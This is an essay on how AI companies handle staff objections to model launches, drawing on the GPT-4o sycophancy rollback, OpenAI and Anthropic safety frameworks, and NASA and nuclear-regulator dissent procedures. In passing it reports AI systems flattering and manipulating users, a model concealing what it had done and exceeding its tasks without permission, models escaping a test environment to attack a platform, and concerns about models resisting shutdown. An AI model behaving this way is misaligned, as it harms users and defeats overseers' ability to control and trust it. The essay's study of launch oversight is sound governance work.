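# Time-limited holds, reasoned overrides and duties to answer objections to an AI launch

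## What should happen when staff object to a launch and the metrics do not?

Companies that build AI models test each new version before releasing it. Most of these tests produce numbers, such as scores on sets of problems, rates of harmful answers, and the share of users who prefer the new version to the old one. Staff also try the model by hand, and sometimes one of them thinks the launch is a mistake even though the numbers look good. An objection here means a recorded statement by a staff member or tester that a launch should not go ahead as planned. The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to approve that launch.

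A company can disregard an objection, let it stop the launch, or follow one of several rules between those extremes. Most of the experience with these intermediate rules comes from spaceflight, nuclear regulation, medicine, government and company law. AI developers have much less, but OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of one launch that went ahead despite its testers' doubts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

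OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, for instance through flattery or easy agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

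OpenAI's review process at the time had four main parts. In offline evaluations, staff ran the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and used the scores to estimate how useful people would find it. In hands-on tests, which the company informally called vibe checks, experienced model designers spent a long time with the model and judged its behaviour without a numerical score. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, and looked for problems that automated tests miss. Safety evaluations checked whether the model met a minimum standard, mostly against direct harm by malicious users, with further tests on subjects such as suicide and health. In A/B tests, staff gave some users the new version and compared them with the rest on how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they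 preferred, and how they used the product.

OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts), but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its account includes no rule for how to respond to a bad vibe check.

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure inside the company. Model Behavior,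 the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran its vibe check, and a member told the reporters that HH had felt off.

The order of events matters a little because, if the newspaper has it right, the testers were voicing doubts about a candidate that had already won the A/B test. OpenAI lists the vibe check before the A/B test, but it presents the list as categories, not strictly as a sequence.

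The two accounts differ more on what the testers flagged. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. It adds that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a sharper warning, that HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

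Both accounts can be true, because the Slack channel may be part of the discussion that OpenAI mentions, held outside the formal test and never entered in its results. If so, the people who had a name for the problem were discussing it on Slack while the launch review received a vaguer remark. No tester recommends against launching in either account, so it is not clear that anyone objected in the strict sense.

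OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' subjective flags alone, despite good evaluations and good A/B test results. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users. Neither account names the person who decided or reports that anyone answered the testers.

Complaints began at once. One user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday, three days after the release was complete, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The version it restored, called GG internally, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman,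 the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them.

The favourable A/B results were weak evidence against sycophancy because the test measured much the same thing that training had just rewarded, namely whether users liked the answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first explanation published on 29 April, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its longer account three days later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Of the review stages, only the vibe check assessed the model's personality without relying on existing test scores or counts of user approval.

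The offline evaluations could have supplied another such view, but none that OpenAI ran before deployment tracked sycophancy. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the company's plain admission of this and hoped it would now have an evaluation for every goal in the Model Spec. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. So the testers were uneasy about something that OpenAI could have tested but had not. That makes HH an easier case than an untestable worry, where nobody can name an observation that would confirm or remove the concern.

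### OpenAI's promise to block launches

OpenAI said the launch was the wrong call and promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an extra "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch. It would also explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for stopping a launch. Its most far-reaching commitment was to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B test results are good.

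The promise is strong as a principle and reverses the reasoning that let HH through, but it is hard to apply as a rule, at least without further internal rules. It leaves open who may object. Model Behavior presumably can, but a safety engineer on another team, an outside red-teamer (someone the company asks to attack the model and find its weaknesses) or an alpha volunteer might also have a qualitative signal to report. It sets no limit on how long a block lasts, so a launch might wait for a fix, for a new test, or for the objector to give way. It also requires someone to approve the model's behaviour but does not require anyone to reply to the person who doubted it.

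A company must also decide how strong a signal has to be to block a launch. Lambert (2025), who works on this kind of training, observes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that odd-seeming models are common in AI development and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. Few models would launch if any report of oddness blocked them, but if the decision-maker may weigh each report freely, the company could have launched HH under the new promise too.

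A later case bears on part of the promise. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing that the model hid what it had and had not done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. In May 2025 OpenAI had still been using its deception tests mainly to follow progress, so the cancellation is decent evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a launch. It is not evidence about objections that the metrics fail to support, because here the metrics supported the researchers' concerns. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the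 model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions.

Some insiders doubt that better rules are the answer. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and blamed its culture, particularly rushing from launch to launch with too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his criticism and the company's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a rule about objections will do little unless it also gives someone time to investigate them.

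### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker who faces an objection can err by launching a faulty product or by delaying a sound one. A rule that prevents more faulty launches by giving objections more force will also tend to delay more sound ones. How much force objections should have depends on how much harm each error does and how often objections are right.

Let p be the probability that the objection is right, L the harm a delay would avert if the product is faulty, and D the loss the delay would cause if the product is sound. If the delay is long enough for staff to find the fault, delaying is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p is greater than D / (L + D). If L is nine times D, a delay is worthwhile when the objection has more than a one-in-ten chance of being right. If L and D are equal, that chance must be more than one in two. A shorter delay lowers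 D, so a company can grant one on weaker grounds, provided staff still have time to find the fault.

L is hard to estimate, even for HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. But those cases are not tied to HH, which was fully live for only a few days. The same article cites a later OpenAI analysis in which 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not measure harm from sycophancy, but it shows how an average can hide a serious problem. At the same rate, a test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such people, too few to move an overall preference score. The consequences also continued after the rollback. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition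 of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that demanded, among other things, records on sycophancy.

The first error may do little harm when a model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it. In HH, OpenAI noticed the fault within days because a vast number of people were using the model, and then took the update back. A delay before launch would arguably not have produced that much evidence so quickly. This argument fails for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of such a model indefinitely for more safety testing. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) gives Altman's reason, which is that nobody can retract weights once they are out.

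The harm from delaying a sound product is easier to overlook, since users never see the version they did not get. Lambert asks whether HH might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI went back no further than the GG update because it did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

That leaves p, which the HH case barely helps us estimate because one known failure does not show how often such objections are right. HH became famous because it launched and failed publicly. When testers feel that a model is off and it then does well, nobody writes a postmortem, and when a company holds a model back, it never finds out how the launch would have gone. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account leaves out how many of them drew similar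 remarks from testers and what the testers made of GG. If they passed GG without comment, the vibe check missed a milder form of the same fault.

Lambert explains why companies without such a record tend to follow the metrics. He estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before the release, and says that researchers, whose core skill is raising measurable scores, trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He also cites a remark by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. The remark fits HH well, but as a claim about how often this happens in general, it is one executive's impression. A company that wanted to know its own p would have to log its testers' doubts before each launch and check them afterwards.

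### From ignoring an objection to a veto

At one extreme the decision-maker ignores the objection, launches, and owes the objector nothing. At the other, someone holds a veto, a power to stop a launch that lasts until its holder withdraws it. Several rules lie between them:

- A duty to answer obliges the company to reply to each recorded concern, usually by a deadline.
- An escalation ladder lets the objector take an unresolved objection to a fixed series of higher managers.
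- A reasoned override allows the decision-maker to launch despite an objection, but only with a signed, written rationale.
- Comply or explain requires the decision-maker to follow a recommendation or state publicly why not.
- An expiring hold is a delay that an objector or reviewer can trigger and that ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

A company can combine these measures, for example by letting a tester trigger a hold of a few days and letting a senior manager end it early with a signed rationale. Whoever designs a hold must also decide whether the launch goes ahead by default if the hold expires and nobody has acted. If it does, a decision-maker who wants to launch can just wait, but if it doesn't, neglect can turn a short hold into something close to a veto.

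For HH, a duty to answer would have forced someone to ask the testers what "off" meant, and they might have found out quickly because a Slack channel on sycophancy was already open. A reasoned override would have recorded who decided to trust the A/B test and why. A hold would have helped only if staff had used the time to build or borrow a sycophancy test, since reviewing the same evaluations again would have shown the same good scores. If a worry can't be tested, staff can't use a hold this way, and the decision-maker would know no more at the end of it than at the start.

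## What does an objection trigger at AI developers now?

OpenAI promised to let qualitative signals block a launch but gave no procedure for doing so. AI developers set out their procedures in safety frameworks, which list the dangers a company tests for, the safeguards it will apply and the people who decide. Two of these frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are specific enough to establish who may object, whether an objection delays anything, whether anyone must reply, and whether a decision to launch anyway is recorded where somebody else will read it.

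In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws such as California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic revises its policy more often. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth that year.

The table covers written rules only, and managers may listen to more people than the rules oblige them to.

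| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | The Safety Advisory Group, through its recommendation. Any employee may report a breach of the framework or a concern about how the company implements it. | Staff, when the company asks for comments on a Risk Report. Any member of staff may report a breach of the policy. |
| Does an objection delay anything? | No. Leadership can decide without the advisory group. | No, although some Risk Reports need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. |
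| Must anyone reply? | No, but the company must investigate reported breaches. | No, but the company must investigate reported breaches. |
| Does an override go on record, and who reads it? | The company documents the group's reasoning and its own justification for accepting the risk. Employees can request a summary, and a board committee can demand reports. | The board and the Trust receive the decision, the Risk Report and the internal comments. |
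| Which risks do the rules cover? | Severe harm, mainly from weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself | Catastrophic risk |

### Why OpenAI's advisers cannot hold up a launch

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company. Before a launch that the framework covers, staff run automated evaluations and compile the scores into a report, along with any observations that should change how the group interprets them. The report could include a tester's doubts about an evaluation. The group then judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it cannot tell, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, consultation with specialists or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report, on its safeguards, and the group can recommend the launch, ask for more safeguard tests or recommend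 different conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

A request for a deep dive delays the launch only for as long as leadership is willing to wait for the results, so it does not act as a hold. OpenAI specifies that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by prolonging the debate.

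The clause has a good reason behind it, since without it the group could block a launch by never finishing its review, and would never have to defend that veto. But OpenAI could have prevented this with a deadline, for example by giving the group ten working days to make its recommendation and barring leadership from launching during that time. As written, the clause also lets leadership decide before the group has formed a view.

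A member who dissents alone has even less influence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, but its framework doesn't provide for minority opinions, so what the chief executive reads may not mention that a member disagreed with the chair. The group is also meant to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

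OpenAI's board has the strongest power in the framework, because it can reverse leadership's decisions or require a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also review decisions and demand reports from leadership. But nothing requires leaders to tell the committee when they have gone against their advisers, so it may have to learn of a dispute through its own inquiries or from someone inside the company. A reversal after launch would help only if OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

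OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. They can then spot an override by comparing the recommendation with what happened. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deploying, but it need not mention that the group recommended otherwise.

### A justification for every model

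Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also documents why it considers the risks that remain after safeguards to be acceptable. This justification must include the foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. These conditions are useful to an objector. For example, if OpenAI has assumed that monitoring will catch most attempts at misuse, a tester who later sees the monitors miss them can point to a condition that the company wrote down.

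OpenAI's justification falls short of a reasoned override, though. OpenAI writes one for every covered model whose risks it accepts, whether or not anyone objected, so the text need not answer or even mention an objection. The advisory group's recommendations inform it, but no named person has to sign it. If the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, the framework provides for a new assessment and an updated report for models under the EU's AI Act. It doesn't provide for automatic withdrawal.

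All of this depends on the evidence that reaches the advisory group, and in August 2026 OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed that evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. That may work well for a concern within one subject, but a concern that spans several, or fits none, probably depends more on whether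 the head of safety notices it.

### Anthropic sends staff comments to the board

Anthropic builds its process around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each covers the company's public models and some internal ones, and explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. In-house experts draft the report. The company then asks staff for comments, particularly on weaknesses in the method, gaps in the analysis and points that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, receive the report and comments, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They pass their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members.

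A dissenting employee's comments are more likely to reach the board at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's directors and trustees receive the comments with the decision, while OpenAI's board committee may have to ask whether anyone disagreed. An Anthropic executive who dismisses a well-argued comment therefore knows that the directors and trustees will see it, although normally only after the approval. Anthropic may use the comments to improve the report, but it has no duty to answer them or explain why it set one aside.

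The timing also weakens the comments. Anthropic does not tie Risk Reports to launches, so it can release a model between two reports, before staff have had this chance to comment on it. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed, but the policy does not require the comment round for that analysis.

The policy in effect gives the board and the Trust a veto each in one case. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk, but wants to go ahead, and a major part of its reasoning is that its own models add little to the danger rivals already create. Either can refuse, and the policy sets no date on which a refusal lapses. Employees cannot trigger this requirement themselves, but a comment showing how heavily a report relies on that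 argument might persuade directors that their approval is needed.

Outside reviewers receive the report later than the board and the Trust. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the main claims. A reviewer's public objection may therefore appear five weeks after the board receives the report, which executives have already approved. Anthropic wants to work towards completing the outside review before the board's review,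 and says it may require this later.

### Reporting a breach and disagreeing with a launch

Both companies give more force to a different kind of complaint, a report that someone has broken the framework. Anthropic's staff can file one anonymously and choose who receives it, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises to protect people who file reports from retaliation. A March 2026 revision lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also promises to track and investigate reports.

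A disagreement about a launch triggers none of this, because a company can follow every rule and still launch something that a tester thinks it should not. The difference has little to do with how serious the problem is. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, one of the lapses it found was a round of evaluations that finished three days late. An investigator can confirm a missed deadline by checking the dates, but has no comparable way to confirm a tester's feeling that something is wrong with a model.

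Which complaints count as breaches depends partly on how strict the rules are. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Under that rule, an employee who found a required safeguard missing could report a breach and argue that a pause was due.

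Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now commits to delay in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research but lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. The same employee would now, in most cases, merely be disagreeing with the company. Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but the change moves a class of objections from the stronger channel to the weaker one.

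### The delays of 2026

Two announcements from August 2026 describe OpenAI stopping work. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out, after evaluations and expert assessments, that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

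OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It can defend that choice, since it was already introducing the controls and had not established that Astra was over the threshold. Still, the company itself decided how much work to pause, even under the rule in its framework that comes closest to an automatic stop.

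OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI was responding both to the doubts about Astra and to an incident in which its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledges that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it will evidently accept such costs and delays when it takes the danger seriously enough.

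OpenAI did not publish an end date for either pause while it was running. It disclosed the length of the first one afterwards. The hold on the largest run was to last until the company had more evidence that its models behave as intended, but it did not specify how much evidence it needed.

OpenAI does have a rule with a time limit, but it applies to training and testing. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a stronger default towards stopping than OpenAI applies to an unresolved doubt from a tester. The difference may be partly justified, because a paused training run is easier to restart than a postponed launch.

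OpenAI attributes none of these delays to a staff objection. Human judgement played some part in the expert assessments of Astra, but those assessments agreed with the evaluations. Test results also supported the later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases show that OpenAI will stop work when it has measured a danger or already suffered an incident, but not what it would do if experts were worried and the scores were good.

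In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not impose a hold because of this doubt, but published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report let outsiders criticise Anthropic's reasoning, whereas OpenAI responded to its uncertainty about Astra by assuming the worse case and restricting work. Developers could adapt either response to a tester's doubt, though both companies used them here for dangers that their frameworks already named.

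### A doubt about a chatbot's manner

HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released despite its testers' unease, probably would not have triggered these rules. The current Preparedness Framework dates from nine days before HH's release began. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and HH's fault was in how it treated people. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being, outside the framework.

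The definitions of harm exclude most such concerns anyway. The Preparedness Framework defines harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. But a chatbot that flatters its users causes harm across many separate conversations. Even the nearly 50 mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found, three of them fatal, would not clearly meet either definition.

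Under the older framework, OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it can build or adopt evaluations that measure it, so an untestable worry does not qualify, however serious it is. A separate list of research categories includes some dangers that the company does not yet understand well enough to track, such as models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these. That work may help with later launches, but it does little for someone who objects to the next one.

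The newer framework lists manipulation again, describing it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as the main examples. A model that agrees too readily with a lonely user doesn't fit that description well. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than evaluations before it. The HH case partly supports that view. But if the company expects to find such problems after release, a tester who raises one earlier has no formal step at which to stop or slow the launch.

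Anthropic's policy is no wider in scope. It addresses the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic refers other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies its most rigorous governance to the most critical threats. Its framework describes how the company identifies risks, analyses a model's capabilities and explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable.

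There is a case for reserving such heavy procedures for catastrophes. OpenAI releases models often, and reviewing every change of tone with formal reports, outside experts and board oversight would be slow and expensive. But people judge a model's manner best by using it, so doubts that no metric confirms are perhaps most likely to arise about manner. A tester at OpenAI who has such a doubt can appeal to the company's promise of May 2025 or look for a manager willing to listen.

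## How does an escalation ladder work, and does it get objections heard?

An escalation ladder specifies in advance which managers must hear an appeal, so a tester doesn't have to rely on luck to find a willing one. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States, both have ladders with detailed published rules. Auditors and critics have studied for decades how NRC staff fare when they use theirs.

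### NASA's Formal Dissent

NASA staff who disagree with a decision can either support it fully anyway or raise a Formal Dissent. NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020, as amended in December 2023) defines a Formal Dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interest and important enough for higher management to review promptly.

NASA's Formal Dissent process starts only when the dissenter documents the disagreement and specifically asks NASA to resolve it as a Formal Dissent. The two sides then work out together which facts they agree on, and each adds its position, reasons and recommendation. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) told engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that each side there also sets out how it sees the risks and effects of the decision.

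The joint statement is probably the part most worth copying. It shows a senior manager only the points in dispute, so the manager doesn't have to work out where two separate accounts conflict. For HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a joint statement would have recorded that nobody had tested for sycophancy, and the obvious next step would have been to run that test.

Both sides then present their views together to the next level of management, so the dissenter doesn't have to rely on a superior to pass the message on. In a June 2020 memo, NASA (2020) also requires that word of the dissent reach at least two levels above the original decision, which makes it harder for the first manager to suppress it. A dissenter unhappy with the outcome or with how managers handled the case can appeal to the next level, and if necessary up to the Administrator, who runs the agency. Any manager who rejects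 a dissent while an appeal is still possible must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

Under the same memo, each centre must keep a list of its dissents, showing the status of each one and how far up it has gone. An AI developer that kept a similar list, and also recorded how each launch turned out, could estimate how often its objectors are right.

NASA added a fast path for urgent dissents in 2020. An internal team had proposed letting each centre settle dissents itself, but NASA's leaders refused because this would have cut off the appeal to the Administrator. Instead, they agreed that a centre's director may declare a dissent urgent and send it straight to the head of the relevant mission directorate or to the associate administrator, NASA's most senior official below the political appointees, without convening a full management council. NASA wanted to stop dissents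 from lingering without a decision. The fast path should help, but a dissenter can't require the director to use it.

Neither path has a deadline, and none of the listed steps suspends the decision while managers consider the dissent. An engineer who files a dissent a week before a launch therefore depends on those managers to act quickly or choose to delay the launch.

### A separate chain for engineers

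An escalation ladder is not much use if every manager on it is trying to meet the same launch date. NASA addresses this with technical authority, a line of responsibility for engineering, safety and health that runs alongside the ordinary line of programme managers. It dates back to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, after which the accident investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

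NASA applied the idea to all its programmes, but in a milder form than the board intended. At Goddard, engineering authority passes from the Administrator through the associate administrator, the chief engineer, the centre's director and several layers of engineering managers to the lead systems engineer on each project. Hyde and colleagues describe the engineering and safety chains as funded and reporting independently of the projects, so in principle a project manager can't cut the budget of an engineer who objects.

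At NASA, the people who hold technical authority are supposed to seek out anyone who may disagree with a decision and warn the project manager if a Formal Dissent looks likely. Once someone files, they guide that person through the appeals, make sure the necessary data arrive in time, and see that NASA records the outcome. A junior engineer who has never argued a case before a director probably needs this help. But the people giving it are also expected to settle the disagreement within the project, without a Formal Dissent if they can, so they may end up talking someone out of a good objection.

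The two chains also meet at the top, because the associate administrator, who delegates engineering authority to the chief engineer, is also NASA's chief operating officer. An appeal to that level reaches someone with less at stake in one project's schedule but much at stake in the agency's overall performance. At the project level, the project manager remains ultimately responsible for the project's safety and success.

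Goddard's engineers use the word "churn" for disagreement that drags on without a decision. Most often, a programme has accepted a risk and the argument continues because nobody has filed a dissent to force a decision. The word also covers people who file too late, who delay decisions by threatening to file, or who keep objecting after a hearing at a level they had considered high enough. Hyde and colleagues add that good engineering does not count as churn.

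Managers might want an escalation ladder too, since a formal hearing can end an argument that would otherwise go on for months. The discussion in OpenAI's Slack channel on sycophancy looks rather like repeated argument without a resolution, because nobody there had to decide anything. But telling people to file a formal objection or drop the matter is fair only if filing is safe.

### Two routes at the nuclear regulator

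Staff at the NRC have one procedure for objecting to a draft and another for objecting to a position the agency has already taken. Before the NRC issues a document, the staff who worked on it sign to show that they concur. Any of them can refuse and file a non-concurrence, which obliges the agency to respond in writing. In an example from *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed an inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, and any of them could have filed a non-concurrence.

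Once the report was out, an inspector outside that group could have filed a differing professional opinion, and so could a reviewer dissatisfied with the answer to a non-concurrence. Under the rules that NRC (2023) adopted, a panel of knowledgeable staff reviews the opinion and makes recommendations. A senior manager then decides and gives reasons. The objector can appeal to the executive director for operations, the top career official, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them. The NRC aimed to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, about ten months in all.

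A non-concurrence is better timed because it is raised while the document is still a draft. The signer normally waits until the NRC has evaluated the objection, so the procedure works a little like a hold. But the signer could go ahead early for a "compelling reason", as Harrison (2018) points out in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review. Harrison recommended that the signer should first have to consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both programmes.

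A differing opinion comes too late to delay anything and can only get a decision changed afterwards. That may still be valuable when the decision concerns a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer might have replaced the model by the time the appeal was over.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found long delays in how the agency handled objections. Objectors at the time first had to file an informal "view", which the agency was supposed to settle in 49 days. Only one of the seven offices examined met that deadline, and the offices' average times ranged from 45 to 198 days. Formal opinions took about 200 days on average, excluding the two slowest cases. Including one that was still open after six years raised the average to almost 700 days, and including the other, which had taken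 five years, as well raised it to more than 900.

Much of this time was spent waiting. In the five-year case, the panel reported in 1991, but the objector didn't get the decision until 1994. One office director took seven months to communicate a decision after receiving a panel's recommendations. The NRC also had no accurate list of the opinions its staff had filed.

Objectors also distrusted the panels. Managers chose two of the three members, and some members had worked on the decision in dispute. A former employee complained that one panellist was in effect checking his own calculations. In another case, the panel's members reported to a director who disagreed with the objector, and they rejected the objection. A later panel that did not report to that director reversed the result. One case can't prove much, but it illustrates why it matters who hears an objection.

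The auditors interviewed 27 people who had filed. Eleven of the 21 who had a view on the programme's effectiveness thought it was not effective. Only nine of the 27 believed the NRC had directly addressed their concern. Yet 18 said they would use the programme again, some because they were convinced their issue was important.

The NRC replied that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus", and should be judged on whether disclosure was accurate, complete and timely, not on whether objectors were satisfied. That is reasonable, since people who lose an argument tend to think badly of the procedure. But the programme was clearly failing on timeliness, one of the agency's own criteria.

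### Fear of reprisal

Sixteen of the 27 told the auditors that people who file face some form of retaliation. In a wider group of 59 interviewees, 18 described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or a chilling effect. The category was broad, with six instances involving panels that skipped an issue or managers who did not follow up on recommendations, and four involving harm to someone's appraisal or career. The auditors recorded perceptions and did not establish that managers had punished anyone.

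But perceptions are enough to keep people quiet. Filers said colleagues close to retirement were more willing to take the risk. One long-serving employee was not afraid for himself but had recently advised a newer colleague not to file.

The inspector general's later surveys reached far more people, with 2,269 responses in 2005, 3,404 in 2009 and 2,981 in 2012. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, concludes from them that 69% of staff were willing to use the two programmes. About 18% thought that raising a concern would harm their careers, and only 61% felt that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The share who knew about the programmes rose from 82% in 2005 to 91% in 2012, so lack of awareness was not the problem.

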